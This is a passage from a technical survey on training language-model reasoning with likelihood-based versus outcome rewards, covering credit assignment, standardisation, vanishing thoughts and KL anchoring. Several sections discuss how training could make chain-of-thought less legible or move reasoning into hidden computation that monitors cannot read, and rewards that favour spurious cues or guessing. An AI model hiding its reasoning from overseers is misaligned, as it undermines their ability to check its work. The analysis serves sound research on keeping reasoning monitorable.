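A thought that keeps several possibilities open may reflect uncertainty more accurately, or it may just be vague. Either way, it would be worded differently from a thought trained to settle on one.

### Credit for parts of a thought

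Some newer methods avoid giving every token in a thought the same push by scoring the target partway through. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut each thought into chunks of roughly equal length. After chunk $k$, the program attaches the correct answer and records its average log-probability per token, $\ell_k$. The chunk's credit is

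$$\Delta_k = \max\big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\big)$$

A chunk earns credit only if it makes the answer more probable than at any earlier point. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.2 before the thought, then 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 after successive chunks. The first chunk earns 0.92, the last earns 0.47 and the middle two earn nothing. Recovering from a dip doesn't count, so the model can't collect credit by making the answer less likely and then more likely again.

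The method, called SWAP, also penalises thoughts that are longer than the median correct response in their group, and most of the penalty falls on the chunks that helped least. Each token's advantage combines the usual outcome advantage with the credits of its own chunk and all later chunks. Li and colleagues found that only 4% of chunks raised the log-probability by more than 0.5. Many of the rest are probably unnecessary repetition. But a chunk that restates a result in plainer words, or explains why the next step follows, may also add nothing to the answer's probability. SWAP would penalise that chunk in an overlong thought even if a human reader needed it.

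*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for credit in a method called MIG. MIG measures progress at each step, but by default it adds the credits together and gives every token in the reasoning the same advantage. In the example above, the total is 1.39. A variant that credits each step separately averaged 64.4% on four text benchmarks, against 64.9% for the closest version with a single total. Each was run only once, so a gap this small may be due to chance.

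Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, assign credit to individual tokens. They start with an advantage for the whole thought, based on the log-probability of the correct answer, and adjust it for each token $z_t$ using

$$r_t = \log \pi(z_t \mid x^{+}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here $x^{+}$ is the prompt with the correct answer added, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. A token tends to gain credit if the model is more likely to write it when the prompt includes the answer. Piao and Park acknowledge that this signal may track "spurious lexical, formatting, or answer-revealing cues".

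The formula has another consequence for wording. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$ splits it into two differences:

$$r_t = \big[\log \pi(z_t \mid x^{+}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\big] + \big[\log \pi(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much more likely the token becomes when the model is given the answer. The second measures how much more likely training has already made the token, so words that have become more likely get extra credit whether or not they relate to the answer. If training had nudged the model towards writing "lantern" to mean "departure", the second term would nudge it further.

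Piao and Park keep the adjustment small by clipping extreme values and preventing any token's credit from reversing the direction of the thought's advantage. At their best setting, the adjustment changes the advantage by at most a tenth. Without these limits, the model repeatedly swung away from its starting distribution. Average accuracy on general benchmarks was 37.0% with both limits, 34.3% without them, and 36.4% with no token-level credit at all. Fewer than 5% of tokens needed clipping, so extreme credits for single tokens, though rare, can move a model's choice of words a long way. Piao and Park measured that movement but not whether people could still read the result.

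| Method | Graded value | Many positions per document | Credit for parts of a thought | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward on exam questions | No | No | No | No |
| RPT | No | Yes | No | No |
| VeriFree | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plain log-probability reward | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| RLP, as tested | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MIG, default version | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SWAP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
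| GeneralThinker | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### The argument that density harms legibility

The argument has three premises:

1. A graded reward separates phrasings to which an outcome reward usually gives the same score.
2. Some of the phrasings that make the target more probable are harder for people to read.
3. Training makes those phrasings more common.

The first premise is almost true by definition, except when the thoughts determine the answer so firmly that the probability is nearly 0 or 1.

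The second premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematically invalid step can earn credit if it makes the reference answer more likely. Dong and colleagues write that an earlier method, which rewarded thoughts for helping to predict the next token, tends to encourage models to repeat the target token in the thought. In both cases, the scorer rewards something other than good reasoning, but an invalid step or a repeated word can still be easy to read.

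A dense reward could also push reasoning towards clearer wording. The scorer was trained on text that people wrote, in which clear working often comes before a correct answer. "It leaves at 3 and takes 2 hours" may well make "5" more probable than a muddled version of the same facts would. If so, a dense reward would favour the clearer wording more consistently than an outcome reward would. Density affects how strongly training responds to differences in phrasing, but it doesn't determine whether the phrasing that raises the scorer's probability for the answer is also easier for a person to follow.

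The third premise depends on the size of the updates, which varies a good deal between methods that use the same reward.

### Four correct thoughts

Suppose a model writes four thoughts on an easy question. They differ only in wording, and each leads to a correct sampled answer. The probabilities of the correct answer after each thought are 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
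| Probability of the answer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −0.030 | −0.020 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Log-probability minus the group mean | −0.010 | 0.000 | +0.010 | 0.000 |
| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | −1.42 | 0.00 | +1.41 | 0.00 |

The outcome reward produces no update for this group. The log-probability reward is slightly higher for C's wording than for A's. With the correction factor $G/(G-1)$ that RLP uses, the advantage is about $+0.014$ for C and $-0.014$ for A.

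This exaggerates the contrast. All four answers are correct about 92% of the time. In the other 8%, at least one thought leads to a wrong answer, and that thought is more often A than C. With the same correction factor, the average outcome advantage over many such groups is about −0.013 for A and +0.013 for C, almost exactly the same as under the log-probability reward. The outcome reward applies this pressure in occasional large updates instead of the log-probability reward's small, steady ones.

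Dividing by the standard deviation, known as standardising, gives every group's advantages a similar spread, however small the original differences were. The log-probability advantages of A and C are now about ±1.4 every time. Standardised outcome advantages still average only about ±0.02, because most groups have no errors and produce no update. On this easy question, the likelihood reward therefore pushes the wording about 60 times as hard as the outcome reward does. Probabilities of 0.9997, 0.9998, 0.9999 and 0.9998 would also give standardised advantages of about ±1.4, unless the program adds a large enough constant to the divisor to dampen them.

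Standardising comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm. Piao and Park standardise their log-probability reward in this way. Li and colleagues standardise both the outcome reward and the chunk credits, and apply the chunk credits only to correct responses. When every answer in a group is correct, only those credits drive the update. Wang and colleagues also standardise, but then weight the likelihood term at 0.01 and the outcome term at 1, which offsets most of the amplification. Dong and colleagues use GRPO for RPT but don't give the formula for the advantage.

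Neither Hatamizadeh and colleagues, in RLP, nor Kwiatkowski and colleagues standardise. Under both methods, questions on which every thought already works put little pressure on wording, and questions with large differences in log-probability dominate the update.

A likelihood reward can press on wording gently or hard depending on whether it is standardised, a step separate from the reward itself. Any experiment that compares the effects of likelihood and outcome rewards on legibility would have to report whether it standardised them.

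### Finding small differences with an outcome reward

An outcome reward can still detect a small advantage in wording if training takes enough samples. Suppose one phrasing leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and another 81%. After $n$ rollouts of each, a rollout being one sampled thought and answer, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.81 \times 0.19}{n}}$$

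This measures the typical size of the chance error. It falls to 0.01, the true difference, at about 3,100 rollouts per phrasing. Even then, the worse phrasing would score higher about one time in six. Halving the error to 0.005 takes about 12,600 rollouts per phrasing. With VeriFree, about 200 thoughts per phrasing would give the same error as 3,100 rollouts, given the spread between thoughts assumed earlier.

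*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit in terms of information. A binary reward carries at most one bit, so $k$ rollouts on a prompt provide at most $k$ bits about which thoughts work. The amount is usually smaller, with each reward carrying about 0.72 bits at a success rate of 80% and about 0.14 at 98%. A graded reward isn't limited to one bit, although much of the information it carries may be about differences other than wording.

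An outcome reward may still affect wording, even though each rollout provides little information. Morris and colleagues also point out that the model generates new samples throughout training. Features related to the reward are repeatedly pushed in the same direction, while the effects of unrelated features tend to cancel out.

RPT samples about two million rollouts over 1,000 steps, with 256 contexts per step and 8 rollouts per context. If a habit of phrasing appeared in half of them and raised the success rate from 80% to 81%, the difference would be about 18 times its standard error. The real figure would be lower, because this assumes that the habit helps equally on every prompt and that the model doesn't change during training. But it could be much lower and the difference would still be distinguishable from noise.

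The same calculation gives a different result for a phrasing that helps on only one question. RPT takes 8 rollouts each time it visits a context, far too few to detect a one-point difference. A graded reward could reveal it immediately if little else varied between the thoughts. Density should therefore matter most for wording that suits a particular prompt, and least for general habits such as dropping articles or switching languages, which an outcome reward has many chances to reinforce if they help.

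Changing what a model does also takes little information. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. With a binary reward, the model scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They give the model's score before this training as 76% for this experiment and 88.2% in a table of results from a different training set-up, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%.

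That comparison was between reinforcement learning and supervised training, so it isn't direct evidence about the choice between rewards. But roughly two million binary rewards could carry up to 256,000 bytes, about ten thousand times the 26 bytes in those 13 numbers. If 26 bytes can noticeably improve a model's maths, the limit of one bit per rollout is unlikely to prevent an outcome reward from changing the model's style.

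### Random changes in wording

Sparse rewards can also change wording that has no effect on the answer. Suppose seven of eight sampled answers are correct and one is wrong. Standardising the rewards gives the thought behind the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The update makes every token in the failed thought less likely, including phrases that had nothing to do with the error. If that thought were the only one written entirely in English, the update would make English less likely.

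Over many groups, these accidental pushes point in different directions and mostly cancel, as Morris and colleagues argue. But ten thousand random pushes of equal size typically still move the wording about as far as a hundred pushes in the same direction. A steady push one-hundredth as strong would move it just as far over the same number of updates. Nothing in either reward would bring the wording back.

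A likelihood reward has less of this noise because it doesn't depend on which answer happens to be sampled. Some noise remains, since irrelevant wording is still reinforced or discouraged along with the rest of the thought unless the method credits parts separately. With the same average pressure, the sparser reward should produce more random drift in wording, and the denser one should shift the wording more reliably toward whatever helps the scorer. Which effect harms legibility more depends on the second premise, and there is little evidence for or against it.

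### Matched comparisons

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with RPT, starting both from the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are average accuracies on maths and science benchmarks.

| What they held equal | RPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 41.69% | 43.35% |
| Computation and number of rewarded tokens | 35.68% | 42.86% |

The RLP paper attributes RLP's lead to its dense reward and the richer credit it provides. The second comparison supports this better than the first, because RPT no longer had more rewarded positions. But RLP's reward is both graded and logarithmic, so the result can't show which property helped. RLP also doesn't assign credit to separate parts of a thought, so that kind of credit can't explain its lead.

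The model trained with RPT may have learned very little in the second comparison. It scored 36.66% on maths and 34.38% on science, compared with the 35.96% and 34.50% that Hatamizadeh and colleagues report elsewhere for the model before training. This is probably because a small model without prior training in reasoning rarely predicts the exact token, and a group of predictions that are all wrong produces no update. Even the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that Dong and colleagues started from was right only 3.31% of the time on their easiest positions when it reasoned before predicting. After RPT, it was right 45.11% of the time.

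Both comparisons measured accuracy, not legibility. Grading the thoughts from the second comparison for legibility wouldn't be a fair test, because training had barely changed the RPT model, and its thoughts might well be closer to the original model's language for that reason alone.

Dong and colleagues also tried what they call a dense reward in RPT, and it performed about as well as the binary one. A correct prediction still earned 1, but a wrong one earned the probability that the model gave to the wrong token from the context alone. This reward measures how plausible a wrong guess was, so two thoughts that lead to the same guess always earn the same amount. It adds no pressure on the wording of a thought except through the guess, so we can learn little about likelihood rewards from this result.

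Piao and Park ran a cleaner comparison of the two rewards as baselines for their own method. They trained one model with a binary reward and another with a standardised log-probability reward, using the same starting model, data and algorithm. Average accuracy on maths and science was 31.48% with the binary reward and 31.49% with the log-probability reward. On general benchmarks, the log-probability reward did better, averaging 36.37% against 34.56%. Wang and colleagues found that the binary reward did better with a larger model, averaging 63.9% on text benchmarks against 60.5% for a likelihood reward on the whole thought, so a denser reward evidently doesn't guarantee better learning.

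Piao and Park compared their two models only on accuracy, and the models were almost equally accurate on maths and science. If readers found one model's reasoning easier to follow, the difference would therefore be hard to attribute to that model having learned more or less. Having people read reasoning from both models would be an easy way to begin testing the argument about density.

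## When likelihood rewards shorten or remove the reasoning

The argument about density assumes that the model keeps writing thoughts, but under likelihood rewards it sometimes almost stops. The main evidence comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta, who ran probably the closest comparison of the two rewards. They trained the same models on the same data with the same code under different rewards, and recorded accuracy, the probability of the reference answers and the length of the thoughts. They did not assess whether anyone could read the thoughts.

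### The experiment

The study used two instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Two of its four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), contain maths problems with short answers. The other two, NuminaProof and Alpaca, have mostly long answers and about 50,000 training examples each. NuminaProof pairs theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca pairs general instructions with replies.

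Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards:

- the outcome reward
- VeriFree's reward, the probability of the whole target
- the average probability of the target's tokens, similar to a method called RLPR
- the log-probability of the target, either in total or divided by the target's length
- the reward from JEPO, a method that scores a group of thoughts together

They also fine-tuned each model to give the reference answers with no thought. If a model with thoughts can't beat that baseline, its thoughts aren't helping it predict the answers.

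The outcome reward appears only in the maths results, because no simple program can check a proof or an open-ended reply. The main maths runs also sampled 32 thoughts per question and used a weak anchor to the starting model (weight 0.001), while the long-answer runs sampled four thoughts per question and the main ones had no anchor. These differences make it safer to compare rewards on one dataset than to compare short answers with long ones.

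### Short answers

The table compares results after training for the outcome reward and the total log-probability reward, averaged over two runs. "Greedy" accuracy is for answers built from the most probable token at each step, and "sampled" accuracy is for answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities.

| | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
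| Greedy accuracy, outcome reward | 42.7% | 55.9% | 28.6% | 38.3% |
| Greedy accuracy, log-probability | 43.3% | 56.8% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
| Sampled accuracy, outcome reward | 41.4% | 55.4% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| Sampled accuracy, log-probability | 34.7% | 44.2% | 18.0% | 25.8% |
| Thought length before training | 327 | 222 | 355 | 218 |
| Final length, outcome reward | 321 | 452 | 295 | 454 |
| Final length, log-probability | 299 | 381 | 437 | 533 |

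As described earlier for Llama on MATH, the log-probability reward reduces accuracy little or not at all in every column unless the model samples its answers. It also does far better than the outcome reward on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 3 means that the model gave the correct tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of one third. Llama's perplexity on the MATH answers was 2.2 with the log-probability reward, 2.6 after fine-tuning without thoughts and 13.9 with the outcome reward. Outcome training raised Qwen's perplexity on the DeepScaleR answers from 13 to 35. The logarithm's sensitivity to small probabilities probably explains much of the gap between the two rewards.

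The early dip in thought length under log-probability rewards was temporary, and it did not occur under VeriFree or the outcome reward. By the end of training, thoughts on MATH were shorter under the log-probability reward than under the outcome reward, though Llama's gap of 22 tokens is smaller than the spread between its outcome-reward runs. On DeepScaleR, thoughts were longer under the log-probability reward, by almost half for Llama. Repeats with four thoughts per question gave the same pattern, except that Qwen's lengths on DeepScaleR were nearly equal under the two rewards.

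So on short answers, there is little reason to expect a likelihood reward to make the reasoning shorter by the end of training, although a developer who stopped during the dip would see shorter reasoning.

### Long answers

On long answers, the thoughts nearly vanished and did not come back.

| | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought length before training | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
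| Log-probability | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| Average probability | 9 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| JEPO | 34 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| VeriFree | 470 | 225 | 59 | 17 |
| Perplexity before training | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Perplexity, log-probability | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuning without thoughts | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |

These lengths include formatting, which presumably accounts for about five tokens, the recorded thought length for the models that Kwiatkowski and colleagues fine-tuned without thoughts. Llama's nine-token thoughts on proofs would then contain about four tokens of text, and Qwen's essentially none.

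The last two rows are identical to two decimal places. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability training had effectively become ordinary fine-tuning. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites their work in a related warning that apparent gains from log-probability rewards may partly reflect shorter thoughts rather than better reasoning.

The rewards that shortened the thoughts all still reflect small improvements when the target is long. VeriFree's reward does not, which is why it didn't shorten the thoughts on proofs. The logarithm can't be the whole cause, because average probability has no logarithm and shortened the thoughts just as much. The size of a log-probability summed over a long proof can't be the whole cause either, because dividing it by the proof's length still gave thoughts of 9 tokens for both models.

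VeriFree's results on Alpaca fit less well with the idea that only likelihood rewards remove thoughts. Llama's thoughts fell from 134 tokens to 59, and Qwen's from 84 to 17. Some Alpaca replies are probably short enough for VeriFree to give a usable reward. An outcome reward based on exact matching would push training in the same direction on average, so it might have removed those thoughts too.

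A four-token thought gives a reader nothing to check, even though it is neither garbled nor encoded. This matters less when the answer contains its own reasoning. A person can read a written proof line by line, although it leaves out the approaches that the model considered and dropped. A reply to a general instruction may contain no reasoning.

### Why shorter thoughts might earn more

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the shortening, but they tested one possible cause. If the starting model already predicts the target better after short thoughts than after long ones, training will favour short thoughts from the first update. Before any training, they had Llama write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 random problems from MATH and 100 from the proofs dataset. They then measured the correlation between a thought's length and the log-probability of the answer.

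The correlation between thought length and the proof's log-probability depends on whether it pools different problems. Suppose thoughts of 100 and 200 tokens on one theorem give its proof log-probabilities of −40 and −42, while thoughts of 300 and 400 tokens on another give −30 and −32. Across all four, longer thoughts tend to give higher log-probabilities, but within each theorem, the longer thought gives a log-probability 2 lower. Advantages are computed only among thoughts on the same prompt, so training would shorten the thoughts on both theorems.

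On the proofs, the pooled correlation was slightly positive, but the average correlation within a problem was clearly negative. On MATH, both correlations were negative for log-probability, but the average within a problem was slightly positive for plain probability, which fits the fact that there was no dip under VeriFree.

Taking the logarithm penalises very low probabilities heavily, which could explain why the same thoughts give opposite correlations on MATH. Suppose short thoughts on a problem always give the answer a probability of 0.1, while long thoughts give it 0.5 half the time and 0.0001 the other half, when the reasoning goes wrong. The average probability is 0.1 for short thoughts and 0.25 for long ones, so VeriFree gives the long ones a higher reward on average. The average log-probabilities are −2.30 and −4.95, so a log-probability reward is higher on average for the short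 ones.

A negative correlation doesn't have to mean that length does harm. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that shorter ones were typically more likely to be correct. The paper attributes this to bad starts, which lead to longer responses that rarely recover. Cutting such a response short wouldn't repair its start, but a policy-gradient update would still make short thoughts more likely. Because the correlation is with correctness itself, it could affect an outcome reward too.

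In Meta's study, thoughts also seem to have interfered with the models' predictions at first. Before training, the models predicted the correct answer better directly after the question than after one of their own thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the models were not used to giving answers after a thought.

#### Weak credit for long thoughts

Another hypothesis is that long thoughts take longer to improve, because a single reward for a whole thought gives little information about which of its 400 tokens helped. Short thoughts could then do better until the long ones caught up, which would explain the dip and recovery on maths. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why VeriFree produces no dip. They also note that if the hypothesis were right, forcing the model to keep writing should eventually help, and it did not.

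*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific weakness in probability rewards. The researchers compared the rewards of thoughts that ended in correct and incorrect answers on two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The rewards for correct and incorrect answers became more alike as the thoughts got longer. Rewards within a group also varied less, which leaves a method such as GRPO with little to compare.

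They offer a mathematical explanation, which starts from the identity

$$\log \pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z) = \log \pi(z, y^{\ast} \mid x) - \log \pi(z \mid x)$$

Earlier work found that long texts of equal length from one model tend to have similar log-probabilities per token. If so, both terms on the right depend mostly on length, and their difference depends less on what the thought contains. The proof relies on the assumption that the remaining differences between individual thoughts shrink with length, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem.

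When a model's thoughts earn similar rewards, developers have a reason to shorten them, although the similarity doesn't itself push the model towards shorter thoughts. The method that Kao and colleagues propose penalises unnecessarily long thoughts when the rewards are close together. They report gains of up to 4 percentage points over RLPR on six of seven benchmarks. A penalty like this may remove only repetition, but it could also remove explanations that a reader needs, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

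#### Computation inside the network

Long answers may also let a model reason without writing its reasoning down. A language model runs its layers once for every token, and later passes can use the intermediate results of earlier ones. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 passes, while a single number takes only a few. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model could carry out a hidden chain of thought during a long answer but would need a written one before a short answer. They propose testing this with answers of intermediate length.

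They didn't examine the models' internal computation, and there is a simpler explanation for the proofs. When the program scores a reference proof, the network predicts each token with all the earlier lines in its context. Those lines already contain written working, so a thought before the proof may add little. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model received several candidate solutions in its prompt, and its thoughts quickly shrank during reinforcement learning. Often it just repeated the placeholder text from its instructions. Training it without thoughts reduced its performance only slightly.

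The correct explanation matters for monitoring, because a monitor loses information if training moves reasoning from the thought into the network, but loses very little if the thought wasn't contributing to the answer. Meta's results fit the more harmless explanation better, because the thoughts were already making the answers harder to predict before training began. The results don't rule out that the network was reasoning internally all along.

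### Attempts to keep the thoughts

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways to stop thoughts from disappearing on long answers. One was to strengthen the anchor to the starting model. Another was to add a penalty for short thoughts:

$$R_{\text{length}}(z) = r \cdot \min(|z| - l_0,\; 0)$$

The reward falls by $r$ for every token a thought is short of the threshold $l_0$. The thresholds tested were 100, 150, 300 and 500 tokens. The value of $r$ is the rise in reward over the first 40 steps of an earlier run divided by the fall in thought length, so that the penalty roughly cancels what the model had gained by writing less. If the reward had risen by 20 while thoughts shortened by 400 tokens, $r$ would be 0.05 per missing token.

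Both measures preserved the thoughts but made the correct answers less probable. At least with this amount of training, keeping a readable thought on these tasks meant accepting worse predictions.

The third approach was a warm start. The starting model wrote thoughts for the training questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it to give the reference answers after those thoughts, without training it on the thoughts themselves. This got the model used to answering after a thought. When they applied likelihood rewards on the proofs, the thoughts still shrank but settled at around 100 to 200 tokens. Perplexity stayed close to that of fine-tuning without thoughts and was no better for the same amount of computation.

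The warm start therefore seems to lose the least predictive performance of the three, although it requires an extra stage of training. Its result also supports the idea that unfamiliarity with thoughts was part of the problem. It is unknown whether the surviving 100 to 200 tokens contained useful reasoning.

### Longer training with JEPO

An earlier study found that thoughts can eventually pay off on long answers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduced JEPO, which scores a group of $G$ thoughts together:

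$$R(z_1, \dots, z_G) = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

JEPO averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so one bad thought does less damage if another in the group is good. In the example above, where long thoughts give the answer a probability of 0.5 or 0.0001, four long thoughts score −1.90 on average and four short ones −2.30, so JEPO would favour the long thoughts that a plain log-probability reward discourages. This may be why Llama kept 34 tokens of reasoning on proofs, instead of 9, when trained with JEPO in Meta's later study, though 34 is still very few.

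Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on a collection of about 58,000 proofs, holding some back for testing. At both sizes, JEPO predicted the test proofs better than fine-tuning without thoughts, both after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training. The lead at the end of training is stronger evidence, because the comparison at equal passes somewhat favours JEPO, which uses extra computation to generate four thoughts per theorem.

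Kwiatkowski and colleagues put the different outcome down to training, noting that the earlier study trained for about ten times as long. The published settings differ in several other ways:

| | Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion |
| Questions per update | 8 | 128 for the smaller model, 64 for the larger |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000004 |
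| Anchor weight on long answers | None in the main runs | 0.001 |
| Advantages | Not standardised | Standardised, then limited to between −1 and 1 |

Any of these settings could have helped preserve the long thoughts. For instance, a learning rate 25 times lower gives a model more time to discover useful long thoughts before it stops producing them. No experiment has changed these settings one at a time.

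We also can't be sure that the thoughts survived, because Tang and colleagues don't report how long the thoughts were on proofs. They do write that thoughts before long answers tend to be "a high-level outline", with much of the work left to the answer. Such an outline can be legible even if it omits most of the steps.

The thoughts may not be responsible for JEPO's lead. Its update includes supervised training on the target after each thought. When Tang and colleagues removed that part for the 70-billion-parameter model, its predictions plateaued at a worse level, so rewarding the thoughts alone was not enough. Training on the same proof after several different thoughts could also help the way varied training examples do, even if the thoughts contain no useful reasoning. A test with the thoughts deleted or swapped between theorems would help settle this.

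### Shorter thoughts under outcome rewards

Outcome rewards can also shorten thoughts. In Meta's results, Llama's thoughts on DeepScaleR fell from 355 tokens to 295 under the outcome reward, while its accuracy rose. A clearer case is *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), in which Dong, Gupta and colleagues at Netflix trained models to give yes-or-no verdicts on matters such as whether a user's query was sensitive. They rewarded the models only for agreeing with human annotators.

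A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 shortened its thoughts from about 300 tokens to 170 on the sensitivity task, and from about 280 to 150 on a task about response quality. Its accuracy fell on both. The researchers attribute this to guessing, which earned at least as much reward as reasoning and improved faster during training. Even 150 tokens is a substantial paragraph, and far more than likelihood rewards left on proofs, although the researchers describe the thoughts as collapsing towards zero length.

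In both studies, the reasoning became shorter where it contributed little to the reward. Outcome training tends to use maths and code, where written reasoning helps a great deal, while likelihood rewards can also be used on texts where it helps less. Some of the apparent difference between the rewards may therefore come from the tasks developers choose for them.

The Netflix experiments also show that rewarding length can make thoughts worse. When the researchers added a bonus that grew with every token, the model produced repetitive nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens. They then penalized thoughts that fell short of a target length, using the same form of penalty as Meta's study. Thoughts grew to almost 1,000 tokens, but the researchers describe the added text as coherent filler that did not help the model decide. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report only that their penalty kept thoughts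 long, so those thoughts may have been padded too.

The version that worked gave the length bonus only when the answer was correct. Reasoning on the sensitivity task stayed at about 980 tokens, and the model's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both verdicts equally, rose from 0.805 before training to 0.851. This solution requires checking the answer, which developers can't easily do with proofs and open-ended replies.

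## How far training stays anchored to the pretrained model

Even when a model keeps writing its thoughts, training can move their wording away from ordinary language. A model's readable English comes mostly from pretraining, so developers can protect it by charging the model for moving away from the pretrained distribution. They do this by subtracting a KL penalty from the expected reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[R(z)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\right]$$

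Here $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the anchor relative to the reward. The KL divergence is zero when the policy matches $\pi_0$ and large when the policy often writes thoughts that $\pi_0$ would rarely write.

### The best policy under an anchor

For a single prompt, the policy is a list of probabilities that sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best list by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability to zero:

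$$R(z) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the sum at one. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^{\ast}(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the best policy is the pretrained distribution with each thought's probability multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and the total rescaled to one.

With a log-likelihood reward and $\beta = 1$, the exponential cancels the logarithm:

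$$\pi^{\ast}(z \mid x) \propto \pi_0(z \mid x)\, \pi_0(y^{\ast} \mid x, z) \propto \pi_0(z \mid x, y^{\ast})$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the pretrained model's posterior, the probability it gives each thought once the target is known. This is the strongest argument that likelihood rewards preserve ordinary language, because a thought becomes common only if it was already plausible before that target under the pretrained model. "Lantern 3, orchard 2, so harbour 5" would probably make the answer no more likely than the plain version does, so it would stay rare by comparison. RLP's predictive gain leads to the same posterior, since its baseline again cancels.

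The argument holds only if the scorer stays fixed at the pretrained model and each prompt has one target. In RLP, the scorer changes along with the policy. A document can also continue in several ways, and the best policy then weights each thought by the exponential of the average log-probability of those continuations given the thought. The resulting distribution isn't the posterior for any one continuation. Even a posterior wouldn't guarantee reasoning, since a thought that just states the answer makes the target very probable.

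*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) applies the same formula to an outcome reward of 1 or 0 for the whole output, thought and answer together. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, $\exp(1/\beta)$, so correct outputs keep their pretrained proportions. Suppose the pretrained model is 400 times more likely to write a derivation in plain English than one in mixed English and Chinese, and both always lead to the right answer. The English one stays 400 times more likely at every $\beta$ above zero.

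As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of wrong outputs also goes to zero, which leaves what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the pretrained model restricted to correct outputs. Of all the policies that are always right, it has the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model, equal to the natural logarithm of one over the pretrained model's success rate. A model that starts out right 10% of the time could therefore become always right with a divergence of only 2.3 nats, however long its outputs are.

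A likelihood reward also doesn't change these proportions when every thought makes the target certain, because every thought then gets a reward of 0. But hardly any thought makes a long target certain, so thoughts should get exactly equal rewards much less often than under an outcome reward.

### What a weak anchor allows

In the main experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, $\beta$ was 0.001 or zero, far below 1. The table shows how much the best policy changes the odds between two thoughts when one thought gives the target a slightly higher probability than the other. Expected correctness is the outcome reward averaged over sampled answers, and the scorer is fixed.

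| Probability of the target after each thought | $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by, expected correctness | Odds multiplied by, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.81 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.80 and 0.81 | 0.001 | about 22,000 | about 250,000 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 1 | 1.001 | 2 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.001 | about 2.7 | $2^{1000}$ |

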